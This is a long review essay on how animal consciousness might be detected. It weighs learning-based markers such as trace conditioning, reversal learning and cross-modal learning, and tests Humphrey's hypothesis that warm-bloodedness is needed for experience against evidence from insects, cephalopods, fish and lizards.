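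Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, argues in *Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026) that nearly all the human evidence fails to separate consciousness from signal strength, meaning how well a perceiver can discriminate a stimulus. Glasses give a short-sighted person a stronger signal from the same road sign, and attention can also strengthen a signal. According to Michel, almost every technique for making a stimulus unconscious works by weakening the signal, often until it is useless. An experiment that compares a clear stimulus with a masked one may therefore be comparing good vision with almost no vision.

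Harder tasks need stronger signals. Michel remarks that he could lift a 20-gram weight as well as an Olympic weightlifter, and that the difference between them would appear only with heavier weights. Similarly, a somewhat weakened tone could be strong enough for delay conditioning but not for trace conditioning. That would produce Clark and Squire's original contrast whether or not consciousness plays any role.

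Gottlieb has evidence for this interpretation. In Clark and Squire's own work, distracted people failed at trace conditioning even when they already knew how the sounds and puffs were related. Distractions during the gap also reduce trace conditioning in mice. Trace conditioning also occurs in sleep and under anaesthesia, when subjects are not working out a rule. Gottlieb cites a 2012 experiment by Arzi and colleagues that found it in sleeping people.

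Michel's other main example is instrumental learning, in which an animal or person learns to act for a reward. Skora and colleagues found that people couldn't learn this way from masked stimuli and concluded that it requires consciousness. But monkeys with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can. Human patients with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there, in some tasks correctly up to 90 percent of the time. Michel's explanation is that masking ruins the signal, while blindsight removes awareness but leaves a fairly strong signal.

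The objection is a serious problem for Birch's masking test. If trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning are all harder than delay conditioning, a weaker signal could prevent all three and leave delay conditioning intact, and Birch would count that pattern as evidence of consciousness. Michel raises a similar objection to a 2021 study by Ben-Haim and colleagues, which reported that a 250-millisecond cue made both rhesus monkeys and people quicker to look at a target, while a 33-millisecond cue made them slower. He argues that the shorter cue also provided a much weaker signal, perhaps too weak for learning the rule. He would want to see the monkeys get worse as the hidden cue became stronger, since a weak signal could not explain that.

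Some of the human results are more vulnerable than others. The arrows in the experiment by Travers and colleagues differed greatly in duration. The hidden ones still affected people's responses, though their signal could have been too weak for learning. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* (2016), Weidemann and colleagues gave people tasks that required them to attend to the visual stimuli. Many still failed to notice that one stimulus predicted a puff of air, and those people didn't learn to blink in response to it. Inattention can't easily explain their failure to learn. But they had consciously seen the stimuli, so this experiment also concerns knowledge of a rule rather than conscious perception.

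The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts much of this criticism but thinks Michel's remedy may go too far. Michel wants experimenters to match signal strength in the conscious and unconscious conditions. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), Schwitzgebel compares this to studying whether height helps in basketball while holding bone length constant. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, so height can vary while bone length stays the same, but comparing morning players with evening players would miss most of the effect of being tall. If global workspace theory is right, being able to discriminate a stimulus may be part of being conscious of it, in which case matching discrimination would remove some of what the experiment was meant to study.

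Michel answered in the comments that the separation in blindsight is far larger than a centimetre or two. He also distinguished the full demand from a weaker one, that an unconscious condition must at least leave people with some usable perception. Otherwise, he said, an experimenter could seem to prove that even simple conditioning requires consciousness, just by making the stimulus almost invisible. Schwitzgebel agreed with nearly all of that. The weaker demand is enough to cast doubt on much of the evidence for the three abilities, so a supporter of the cluster-approach can't avoid the problem by siding with Schwitzgebel.

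A few experiments do meet the full requirement. Persaud and colleagues studied GY, a man with blindsight, and adjusted the stimuli until he discriminated them equally well in the normal and blind parts of his visual field. When he had to bet on whether his answers were right, he bet less well in the blind part. In another task, where he had to say where a stimulus was not, he did worse than chance in the blind part, and worse still as the stimulus became clearer. Michel takes this as preliminary evidence that consciousness helps people to judge their own accuracy and to override an automatic response in favour of a new rule. These abilities may be better markers than Birch's three, although the evidence comes mostly from one patient. As for the other proposed markers, Michel (2025) wrote in a talk abstract that until someone does the research properly, finding such functions in animals "should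 not convince the skeptics one bit".

### Why clustering is evidence at all

Even if each marker is doubtful, a tendency for them to occur together needs an explanation. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (Shea, 2012) starts from the ordinary signs that a person has seen something: they can say so, press the right button, use the information in their plans and remember it later. People who show one of these signs usually show the others. Shea suggests treating consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature independently of how we recognise its members. Water, for example, was first identified as a clear, drinkable liquid. Once people knew its underlying nature, they could recognise ice as the same substance although it is not liquid.

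Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, compare the cluster approach to the history of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever and an examination of the abdomen. By studying which signs went together, they separated a form that spread in outbreaks from one with a longer incubation period, and eventually found that different viruses caused them. Doctors can now use a test for a virus to overrule a diagnosis based on the symptoms that led to its discovery. Bayne and Shea hope that consciousness research can progress in the same way. They define a natural kind broadly, as a collection of properties that "cluster together better than chance for a univocal reason".

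A shared mechanism can make abilities occur together much more often than they would by chance. Suppose that 30 of 100 species have such a mechanism, that a species with it has a 90 percent chance of showing each of three abilities, and that a species without it has a 5 percent chance. Each ability will then appear in about 30 species, and about 22 species will have all three. If the abilities were just as common but independent, only about three species would have all three. Researchers who found 22 would have good reason to look for a common cause.

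The marks of consciousness might cluster because of a common cause other than consciousness. Besides a good memory or shared ancestry, Bayne and Shea mention a way of processing information that could occur in any material, the electrochemical properties of neurons, and how brains happen to develop. Strokes, for instance, tend to produce certain deficits together because one artery supplies several brain regions. Clustering shows that there is something to explain, but researchers need other evidence to find out what. The human experiments were supposed to provide it, which is why Michel's objection matters so much.

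### When markers disagree: the case of infants

Real markers may also form more than one cluster. Babies can't describe their experiences or follow instructions, so Bayne and colleagues looked at when several behavioural and neural markers appear. They concluded that consciousness emerges in the last three months of pregnancy. *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024), a reply in the same journal, supports the method but points to other markers that appear much later. Whether a newborn counts as conscious then depends on which group of markers one chooses.

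The late markers may require something besides consciousness, such as better memory or control over movement, which takes a baby time to develop. Or the early markers may be unreliable and occur in babies who don't experience anything yet. A third possibility is that the word "consciousness" covers two things that begin at different ages, as "hepatitis" once covered several diseases. We can't decide between these explanations by counting markers, because all three predict an early group and a late group.

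The same thing could happen with species. Suppose cold-blooded animals commonly showed one group of markers but rarely another, while mammals and birds showed both. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on warm-bloodedness could cite the group that cold-blooded animals rarely show, and an opponent could cite the group they commonly show. Researchers should therefore find out whether the markers cluster with one another before asking whether they cluster around a biological property.

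### Unlimited associative learning

A rival set of markers rests on a different argument. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) presents a framework that Ginsburg and Jablonka had developed over two decades. Unlimited associative learning is the ability to keep learning new connections throughout life, with no practical limit on what they can be about. It has five elements.

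- The animal can learn about a compound of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing thing with a particular smell.
- It can learn about stimuli that are new to it and trigger no reflex.
- It can build chains of associations. Once a light predicts food, for example, it can learn that a sound predicts the light (second-order conditioning).
- It can do trace conditioning.
- It can quickly revise how good or bad it takes something to be, for instance when a feeding place acquires a predator.

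Trace conditioning is on both lists, and quick revision is closely related to reversal learning, but the reasoning differs. Ginsburg and Jablonka begin with eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as enough for consciousness when they occur together in a living organism, including a basic global workspace, selective attention, combining features into objects, and telling oneself apart from the world. They then argue that an animal could not do unlimited associative learning without all eight. An animal capable of such learning would therefore be conscious, whereas Birch's three abilities were only meant to raise the probability of consciousness. An animal without this capability might still be conscious in some simpler way.

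Birch and colleagues list predictions that would count against the framework if they proved false. The five elements should tend to develop together in a young animal and to occur together across species. Damage to the hippocampus, which impairs trace conditioning in people, rabbits and rats, should also impair the other elements to some extent. People should be unable to do this kind of learning with masked stimuli, and patients with blindsight should be unable to do it in the blind part of their visual field. The blindsight prediction is especially useful because it largely avoids the problem of weak signals. When Birch and colleagues proposed these tests, researchers had looked for the elements only one at a time, even in well-studied animals such as rats and pigeons.

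Gottlieb argues that the framework relies on particular theories more than it appears to. A marker is useful in a dispute between theories only if it is evidence of consciousness on most of those theories, and defining it without reference to any theory doesn't ensure this. He concludes that trace conditioning and the other elements are each clearly evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories. Birch and colleagues acknowledge a disagreement with higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents itself as being in that state. The five elements don't require this.

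And if the same mechanisms support all five elements, researchers can't count them as five independent tests.

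## Warmbloodedness as a test case

Warmbloodedness suits the cluster-approach better than most of the other candidate properties. Zoologists already know which animals are warmblooded and which are not, both groups contain thousands of species, and the property's main proponent has explained in some detail why he thinks it matters for consciousness.

### Why warmth might matter

Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, begins with a rhesus monkey called Helen. A surgeon had removed her primary visual cortex, and she seemed to be blind. But she still had an intact older visual pathway, which runs to the midbrain and is shared by mammals, frogs and fish. Humphrey coaxed her into reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena without bumping into things and pick peanuts off the floor.

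Humphrey thinks Helen did all this without visual sensations, as people with blindsight do. A frog has only the older midbrain pathway, so he infers that there is nothing it is like for a frog to see, and probably nothing it is like for it to taste or feel pain. This inference is weak on its own, because Helen's midbrain pathway was left over from a system that normally relied on the cortex, whereas a frog's is the whole system and may do more. Humphrey therefore needs to explain what a frog's brain lacks, which he does by imagining a sequence of evolutionary steps.

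1. A simple animal responds to whatever touches its surface, with one kind of wriggle for salt and another for red light. The wriggle expresses whether the stimulus is good or bad for the animal.
2. The brain starts to keep a copy of the commands it sends for these movements. By reading the copy, the animal can tell what is happening to it.
3. The movements stop being useful, and the commands go to the brain's own map of the body instead of to the muscles.
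4. This creates a loop between motor and sensory areas, and activity can keep going round it.
5. Natural selection adjusts the loop until the activity settles into a complex pattern that keeps recreating itself, called an attractor. The animal experiences this pattern as a sensation.

Warmth matters at the fourth and fifth steps. Humphrey, in *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?*, an excerpt from his book *Sentience*, points out that signals travel faster along warm neurons, so they get round the loop sooner. A warm neuron also has a shorter refractory period, the pause after firing during which it can't fire again, so it is more likely to be ready when the signal comes back. Signal speed and refractory period each change by about 5 percent per degree Celsius.

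The total effect depends on how one applies the 5 percent. Temperature rises 22 degrees from 15 °C, his figure for a cold-blooded animal, to a mammal's 37 °C. If each degree adds 5 percent of the original speed, the final speed is 1 + 22 × 0.05 = 2.1 times the original, and the excerpt says that speed would have more than doubled. If the increases compound, the final speed is 1.05^22 ≈ 2.9 times the original, and the 2025 article says that speed nearly triples.

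In a footnote, Humphrey adds that a steady temperature may matter as much as a high one. If the brain's temperature varied, conduction speeds would keep changing and the attractor might not keep its shape, so red could look different from one day to the next.

The rest of Humphrey's case is about how animals live. A lizard slows down when the sun goes behind a cloud, but a mammal can stay active at night and through the winter. He thinks this independence gave warm-blooded animals a use for a stronger sense of self, and that conscious sensations provide it. On his account, the ancestors of mammals and the ancestors of birds each became warm-blooded about 200 million years ago, and consciousness may have arisen no earlier.

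### What the hypothesis predicts

If Humphrey is right, mammals and birds are the only conscious animals alive today. He calls this a hunch and knows it is unpopular. Birch (2025) notes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that scientists increasingly accept that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences.

Humphrey's hunch may be weaker than the claim that warmbloodedness is necessary under the laws of nature. He imagines engineering an octopus to be conscious, and says that the new genes would soon disappear because the animal would gain almost nothing from them. He doesn't object that its cold brain would make this impossible. Taken at face value, his remark leaves conscious cold-blooded animals possible and implies only that evolution never produced any. Both versions lead to the same prediction about living species, but a biological naturalist needs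 the stronger claim.

The octopus argument also assumes that consciousness survives in a species only if it is useful. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, objects to this assumption and quotes an opening statement by Humphrey as an example of it. Some features of animals are by-products of selection for something else. If consciousness is a by-product of some other feature of complex brains, octopuses could have it without needing it.

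Another complication is that Humphrey expects many cold-blooded animals to be clever. He divides animals into three groups. Worms and jellyfish have no consciousness of any kind. Bees, octopuses and frogs are "cognitively conscious", meaning they have something like a global workspace and can weigh up information and make choices, but feel nothing. Parrots, dogs and humans are cognitively conscious and also have feelings. The cluster-approach usually predicts that few cold-blooded animals will pass the learning tests, but this follows from Humphrey's hypothesis only if passing them is a sign of experience as well as intelligence.

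### Octopuses and cuttlefish

In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (2026), Schnell, Browning and colleagues compared the results of more than 120 studies with eight criteria for sentience, most of them related to pain. They found that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six of the eight with high or very high confidence, squid meet five and nautiluses meet one.

The evidence on Birch's three learning abilities is patchier than those totals suggest. Experimenters have reported reversal learning in octopuses since the 1960s, though Schnell and colleagues also cite a contrary study from 2017. Cuttlefish are capable of reversal learning too. But the review lists no experiment on trace conditioning in octopuses.

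The evidence about injury is better. In one experiment that Schnell and colleagues describe, researchers crushed an arm of each of five algae octopuses. All five held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and three later wrapped other arms around it. Uninjured octopuses did neither. This behavior goes beyond a reflex, because an animal that guards a particular place on its body must have some way of representing where the damage is.

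In 2021, Robyn Crook tested whether octopuses value pain relief. She put pygmy octopuses in a tank with two differently patterned chambers and saw which one each preferred. She then injected some with acetic acid and confined them in their preferred chamber, which they afterwards avoided. She injected others with the acid and later with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, then put them in the other chamber for twenty minutes. They came to prefer that chamber. Octopuses given lidocaine without the acid showed no such change. Each group had seven or eight animals.

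Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked a group of octopuses that received acid and then harmless salt water before spending the same twenty minutes in the second chamber. Without that group, the experiment can't rule out that the octopuses were avoiding the place where they were hurt and had no particular liking for the place where the pain stopped. It therefore provides good evidence of avoidance but weaker evidence that octopuses value relief.

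*Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* reports similar results in pharaoh cuttlefish, which groomed the spot where researchers had injected acid into an arm. They groomed more when the acid was stronger, and lidocaine reduced the grooming.

*Designing Brains for Pain* casts doubt on whether octopuses feel pain. An octopus that has lost the inferior frontal system of its brain still swims away from harm and still learns from electric shocks paired with things it sees. That visual learning depends on different lobes. Octopus pain would therefore have to arise separately in several regions, which the article treats as unlikely. This is a problem for the view that octopus pain has a single centre, but less so if several regions can each contribute.

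Mather (2025), an expert sympathetic to the idea of octopus consciousness, partly supports Humphrey's case. In *Consciousness of octopuses*, she credits octopuses with concepts, plans, a mental map of their surroundings and some monitoring of their own apparent pain. But she doubts that cephalopods are socially sophisticated enough to think about other minds, which is one of the abilities Humphrey most wants to see.

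### Bees and flies

To test trace conditioning in a honeybee, researchers strap it into a holder, blow an odour over its antennae for half a second, wait, and then offer sugar. A bee that has learned the connection sticks out its tongue at the odour alone. Dylla, Galili and colleagues (2013), in *Trace conditioning in insects*, report that honeybees can learn this across a gap of 5.5 seconds. Fruit flies learned to avoid an odour when an electric shock followed 15 seconds later. The flies eventually did as well as they did without a gap, but the bees did not, even after as many as nineteen rounds of training.

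Birch counts only full trace conditioning, in which the animal also learns the length of the interval. Pavlov's dogs did this, salivating later when the food came later. The honeybees connected events separated by a gap, but they do not appear to have learned its length. Dylla and colleagues report that how quickly a bee responded was unrelated to the interval in its training. Honeybees have therefore not shown the marker in its full form.

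Traces of odour left in the apparatus might also explain some of the results, since a smell that lingers until the shock arrives leaves no gap between the two. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* avoids this problem by using coloured light instead of odours. The fruit flies still learned to avoid a colour when the shock came after the light went off.

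Bees can apply what they learn through one sense to another. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bumblebees learned to tell artificial flowers apart by whether their scented holes formed a cross or a circle. They then favoured the matching visual pattern, without having learned anything about it by sight. The way they moved over the flowers did not fit well with the idea that they had built up a mental picture of the shape. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues reported that bumblebees that had learned to tell cubes from spheres by sight could do so by touch in the dark, and vice versa. Honeybees can learn to choose whichever smell matches one they have just met, and then apply the same rule to colours.

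These experiments test transfer between senses, which is arguably more demanding than Birch's example of learning that a certain smell goes with a certain sound. Fruit flies have done something closer to his example. In 2023 Zeynep Okray and colleagues trained flies with a colour and an odour together, and the flies later remembered each better than if they had learned it alone. Honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies have also learned reversals.

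Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found in 2024 that bumblebees groomed an antenna more after the researchers touched it with a hot probe.

### Fish and lizards

Early experiments on reversal learning seemed to show the kind of contrast between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals that Humphrey needs. In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman trained animals on a problem and repeatedly reversed which choice was rewarded. Rats and pigeons made fewer mistakes with each reversal, while his fish did not improve. But Bitterman's own laboratory later found that goldfish do improve under different training conditions, so the original failure reflects the training procedure more than the abilities of fish.

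A more striking result came in 2012 from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues offered wrasses and primates two plates of food, one of which disappeared if the animal didn't eat from it first. Adult wrasses quickly learned to start with that plate, and relearned when the experimenters swapped the plates. Juvenile wrasses didn't solve the task, and most of the capuchins, chimpanzees and orangutans were still at chance after a hundred trials. The task resembles a choice that cleaners face every day, since visiting fish leave if they have to wait and resident fish don't. Comparisons of this kind are very sensitive to the choice of task, so the result doesn't show that wrasses are cleverer than apes.

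Lizards have been tested less often. Also in 2012, Manuel Leal and Brian Powell hid food under one of two coloured lids and tested six wild-caught Puerto Rican anoles. Four learned which lid to open, and two of those learned the reversal, when the food was moved to the other lid. This shows that some anoles can learn a reversal, but is little evidence of how easily they do so.

Goldfish and rainbow trout have both learned to link events separated by a gap in time. In goldfish, damage to the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus disrupts this kind of learning but leaves simple conditioning intact, a pattern similar to that seen in people with amnesia. Elephantnose fish, which sense objects by sight and with weak electric fields, can use one sense to recognise an object they learned about with the other.

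There is also some evidence that fish feel pain. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, describes trout that rocked to and fro and rubbed their lips for long periods after being injected with acetic acid. Morphine reduced both behaviors. He thinks these responses go beyond reflexes and make pain a real possibility, but don't prove it.

### The results side by side

A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence, not a failed test. Rats and pigeons stand in for the warm-blooded animals.

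| Animal | Trace conditioning | Reversal learning | Connecting the senses | Attending to an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Yes, but apparently not the interval | Yes | Yes | — |
| Bumblebee | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Octopuses | — | Yes, with one contrary study | — | Yes |
| Cuttlefish | — | Yes | — | Yes |
| Goldfish | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Rainbow trout | Yes | — | — | Yes |
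| Cleaner wrasse | — | Yes, in adults | — | — |
| Elephantnose fish | — | — | Yes | — |
| Puerto Rican anole | — | Yes, in two animals | — | — |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pigeon | Yes | Yes | — | — |

Fruit flies have shown some form of all three of Birch's abilities, and so have honeybees if partial trace conditioning counts. Both are cold-blooded by the usual definition. If the abilities are good markers of consciousness, this counts against warmbloodedness being necessary for it. A sceptic about markers will say that an ability found in fruit flies is weak evidence of consciousness, and it is hard to refute this with more experiments on flies.

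No single fish species in the table has a complete row. Goldfish, wrasses and elephantnose fish diverged a very long time ago, so their results can't simply be combined as if they came from one species. The octopus row also combines results from several species.

The table also contains no clear failures, partly because researchers prefer to publish successes and partly because a failed test is hard to interpret when the animal might have been stressed, uninterested or looking the wrong way. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* likewise reports that wherever a group of cephalopods didn't meet a criterion, the reason was a lack of evidence. The evidence that would most help Humphrey is cold-blooded species failing thorough tests, so there is very little of it.

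### Would play be a better test?

Humphrey can accept the whole table, because he already thinks bees and octopuses learn well but feel nothing. He also has reason to distrust learning as a marker, since he cites experiments by Takashi Isa and colleagues in which monkeys with blindsight learned associations and used working memory. As de Weerd notes, Humphrey prefers to look for sensory play, in which an animal seeks out sensations for their own sake.

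Humphrey looks for five signs: play, a robust sense of self centred on sensation, a notion of "I" and "you", a sense of identity that lasts over time, and the ability to use one's own mind to understand what others feel. He says chimpanzees, dogs and parrots show such signs, while lobsters, lizards and frogs do not. He thinks octopuses don't appear to enjoy seeking sensations either.

This seems too hasty, at least about play. In 1999 Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating plastic bottle. Two of them repeatedly blew it away with a jet of water so that the current in the tank carried it back, much as a person bounces a ball. Two out of eight isn't many, but most people would call that behaviour play if a dog did it.

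In 2022, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues reported on a larger sample of 45 bumblebees, which could walk straight to their food or turn aside to a place with small wooden balls. Each bee rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, with no reward. In a second experiment, other bees preferred a chamber of the colour in which they had previously found balls, which suggests that they had liked it there. In 2025, Tilman Triphan and colleagues put fruit flies in an arena with a slowly spinning disc. Some flies avoided the disc, while others repeatedly returned to ride it.

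A captive turtle also reportedly pushed balls around its tank for years, and cichlid fish reportedly struck a weighted thermometer over and over to make it bounce back. Gordon Burghardt, who studied both, counts behaviour as play only if it is voluntary and repeated, serves no immediate purpose, differs from the serious version of the same behaviour, and occurs when the animal is relaxed. A bee rolling a ball seems to meet these conditions, though bees may have an urge to handle small objects because it helps them with flowers.

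A bigger problem with using play to test this hypothesis is that play might be more common in warm-blooded animals even if it had nothing to do with consciousness. Burghardt has argued that animals play when they have spare time and energy, and that mammals and birds have more of both because their metabolism supports sustained activity and their parents look after them. If so, play is more closely tied to warmbloodedness than trace conditioning is. A high rate of play among mammals and birds would then do little to confirm Humphrey's view, but play in a bee or an octopus would still count against it.

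### Animals that are hard to classify

The hypothesis treats making one's own heat, being warm, and staying at a steady temperature as a single trait. The three usually occur together in mammals and birds, but in other animals one can occur without the others. The last column below applies Humphrey's 5 percent per degree, compounded, and the temperatures are approximate. Neurons adapt to the temperature at which a species lives, so the figures show only what Humphrey's rule implies.

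| Animal | Makes its own heat? | Temperature when active | Steady? | Conduction speed, with 15 °C as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird | Yes | 40 °C | Yes | 3.4 |
| Human | Yes | 37 °C | Yes | 2.9 |
| Naked mole-rat | Yes, but quickly loses it | 32 °C | Only while its burrow is | 2.3 |
| Desert iguana | Very little | 40 °C | No, it cools at night | 3.4 |
| Tropical reef fish | Very little | 28 °C | Fairly | 1.9 |
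| Antarctic fish | Very little | −1 °C | Very | 0.5 |

A desert iguana that has been lying in the sun has a brain as warm as a bird's, so it should be conscious while it is warm if consciousness depends only on the speed that warmth gives a brain. An Antarctic fish has a steadier brain temperature than a person with a fever, so it would meet a requirement for steadiness better than the person does. Humphrey could require both speed and steadiness, but a fish on a tropical reef has a moderately fast brain at a fairly steady temperature, so he would then have to specify how fast a brain must be.

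Hypothermia gives some idea of where such a limit might lie for humans. Someone whose body has cooled to 32 °C is usually confused and drowsy but still conscious, although on Humphrey's rule their neurons conduct about 22 percent more slowly than normal. Below about 28 °C, people generally lose consciousness. This shows that a human brain, which evolved to run at 37 °C, needs warmth to work properly. It doesn't follow that a reef fish's brain fails to produce experience at 28 °C, since it evolved to run at that temperature.

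Some fish are partly warm-blooded. Bluefin tunas and white sharks retain heat from their swimming muscles by passing the warm blood leaving the muscles alongside the cold blood entering them. The opah, a large, round deep-water fish, warms its whole body, including its heart, to about five degrees above the surrounding sea. Humphrey mentions that swordfish heat their eyes on deep dives, which lets them see up to ten times more sharply. The organ that heats their eyes also warms their brains, so swordfish pose more of a problem for his view than his footnote suggests.

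Bumblebees warm their flight muscles to around 30 °C by shivering before they take off on a cold morning, so the bees in the experiments on play and touch could be warmer than their surroundings in a way a worm can't. A defender of the hypothesis might therefore count them as warm-blooded. But the heat is mainly in the thorax, bees let themselves cool down when they rest, and fruit flies are too small to stay much warmer than the air.

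Brain size raises another difficulty. Humphrey's account depends on how long a signal takes to travel round the loop, which depends on distance as well as speed. A loop in a honeybee's brain might be a millimetre long, while one between motor and sensory areas of a human brain might be five centimetres. Even if the bee's neurons conducted ten times more slowly, its signal would complete the loop in a fifth of the time. Delays at the synapses would narrow the difference, but a small cold brain could easily have quicker loops than a large warm one.

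### Thousands of species, but perhaps two events

Suppose biologists eventually found plenty of markers in nearly all of the about 6,500 species of mammals and 11,000 species of birds, and hardly any in other animals. According to Humphrey, full warmbloodedness evolved twice, once in the line leading to mammals and once in the line leading to birds, so the number of independent confirmations of the hypothesis may be closer to two than to 17,000. Species within each line share warmbloodedness by descent. Mice and rats, for example, both inherited it, along with the general plan of their brains and much else.

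In 1985, the evolutionary biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a method for handling this problem, called independent contrasts. It compares how close relatives have diverged since they split, so whatever they inherited from their common ancestor cancels out. This avoids treating each species as a separate piece of evidence.

This invented example has four species, each with a body temperature and a score out of ten for markers. A and B are warm-blooded close relatives, and C and D are cold-blooded close relatives.

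| Species | Temperature | Marker score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37 °C | 8 |
| B | 39 °C | 7 |
| C | 15 °C | 3 |
| D | 17 °C | 2 |

The ordinary correlation between temperature and score is 0.96, which looks like strong support for the idea that warmth matters. In this example, each pair of relatives split one unit of time ago, and the two pairs' ancestors split ten units ago. Felsenstein's method compares B with A, D with C, and the warm pair's average with the cold pair's average.

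Species that have been apart for longer have had more time to drift apart by chance, so each difference has to be scaled. If a trait changes at random and at a constant rate, the expected size of a difference grows with the square root of the time available. The scaled difference is therefore

(x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two values and v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches that separate them. For each pair of relatives the branches add up to 2. For the comparison between pairs they add up to 19, which is 18 for the branches themselves and 1 for the uncertainty in estimating the ancestors from their descendants.

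| Comparison | Difference in temperature | Difference in score | Scaled temperature | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| D minus C | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Warm pair minus cold pair | 22 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The correlation between the scaled differences is 0.46, which could easily be chance with three comparisons. Within each pair, the warmer species has the lower score. All the apparent support comes from one ancient split, and anything else that changed on either side of it would explain the scores just as well.

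Felsenstein designed the method for quantities such as temperature. Biologists have other tests for traits that a species either has or lacks, but Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that the standard ones may indicate a strong association even when each trait evolved only once. For example, all mammals produce milk and have three small bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have both, but this is only one coincidence, however many species of mammals there are.

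Two separate origins are stronger evidence than one, because the same two changes are less likely to occur together twice by chance. There is reason to think that birds are conscious. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) find growing evidence that birds have sensory awareness and self-awareness, and that their brain organisation fits two leading theories of consciousness, though they don't think the findings allow a strong conclusion.

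But mammals and birds share more than warmth. Their forebrains are organised differently, but according to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* they share some principles of how regions connect. Both groups also care for their young and have many neurons for their size. Humphrey himself explains how warmth could contribute to the number of neurons, since nerve impulses use the least energy at about 37 °C and a warm animal can support a bigger brain. With only two events to compare, we can't separate the effects of all these shared features.

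Tunas, swordfish and white sharks are partly warm-blooded. They evolved the ability to retain heat separately from one another and from mammals and birds, and each has cold-blooded relatives. Comparing a tuna with a bonito would therefore add a new contrast, between two animals that live in more similar ways than mammals and lizards do. Crocodiles could add a contrast in the other direction, because some palaeontologists think their ancestors were warm-blooded and that crocodiles lost the trait. If so, Humphrey should expect the crocodile lineage to have lost the capacity for consciousness too, or never to have had time to gain it.

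Shared ancestry weakens the case for warmbloodedness more than the case against it. A positive correlation needs many independent examples, but a single conscious cold-blooded lineage would undermine the claim that warmbloodedness is necessary for consciousness. Arthropods, cephalopods and vertebrates developed complex brains separately, so there are at least three chances of finding such a lineage. If goldfish and rats inherited trace conditioning from a common ancestor, as the role of corresponding brain regions suggests, the ability is more than 400 million years old and can't have come from a change in body temperature 200 million years later.

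### What the evidence supports now

If we trust Birch's markers, warmbloodedness is already unlikely to be necessary for consciousness. The main evidence comes from insects, the only cold-blooded animals with close to the full set of markers. Octopuses and fish also provide evidence against the requirement, but nobody has yet run all three tests on a single species of either. The evidence is therefore closer to one strong counterexample than to several. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, one such counterexample cut the odds that X is necessary to less than a third of their previous value for both the sceptic and the believer. They still disagreed afterwards because they had started so far apart.

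For anyone who shares Humphrey's doubts about those markers, the evidence has changed much less. His claims about selfhood and empathy in octopuses, lizards and frogs are mostly impressions, and few experiments have tested them in a way that would let a cold-blooded animal succeed. Play is the exception, and bees and octopuses have done better on it than he expected. An obvious next step would be for Humphrey to specify in advance what octopus behavior with a floating bottle would change his mind.

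## Other candidate properties: ephaptic coupling, quantum tunnelling and metabolism

Thousands of species are cold-blooded, so researchers testing Humphrey's hypothesis have plenty of animals to compare. Most other candidate properties vary much less. The table starts with those that vary most.

| Candidate property | Variation among animals | Can comparing species test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ephaptic coupling | Probably differs in strength between brains, and between parts of one brain | Yes, if researchers can measure it |
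| Electrical oscillations | Brain rhythms differ in strength and extent | Yes, if someone specifies which rhythms matter |
| Electrochemical signalling between neurons | Sponges have no neurons, but nearly all other animals do | Hardly |
| Electromagnetic fields from mitochondria | Nearly all animals have mitochondria | Hardly |
| Metabolism and autopoiesis | All animals have both | No |

Variation in a candidate property is useful only among animals that might be conscious. Almost every theory already implies that sponges are unconscious, so we would learn very little about whether consciousness requires neurons by finding no markers of consciousness in them.

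### Electric fields as the seat of consciousness

When a neuron is active, charged particles flow across its membrane and through the surrounding fluid, and these currents create an electric field. The fields of many neurons add up, which is why electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity. Most neuroscientists think the fields do little or nothing. The neuroscientist Christof Koch compares them to the sound of a heartbeat, which a doctor can listen to but the body doesn't seem to use.

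Hunt and Jones (2023), in *Fields or firings?*, suggest instead that the fields may be the primary seat of consciousness. They agree that neurons and synapses are necessary, but think that when someone sees a face, for example, the visual circuits process the image unconsciously and only the field they generate is conscious. Ephaptic coupling matters because it lets the field influence the neurons in return. Hunt goes further in Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, writing that ephaptic effects "may really be the primary mechanism for consciousness and cognition".

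Hunt and Jones argue partly from the unity of experience. The brain processes colour and shape in largely separate circuits, with few synapses between them, yet we see a single red ball. They propose that the field joins the two, because it is continuous and extends across circuits that have no direct connection. Neurons firing in step are another possible explanation, but this also happens under anaesthesia and in seizures, when people are unconscious.

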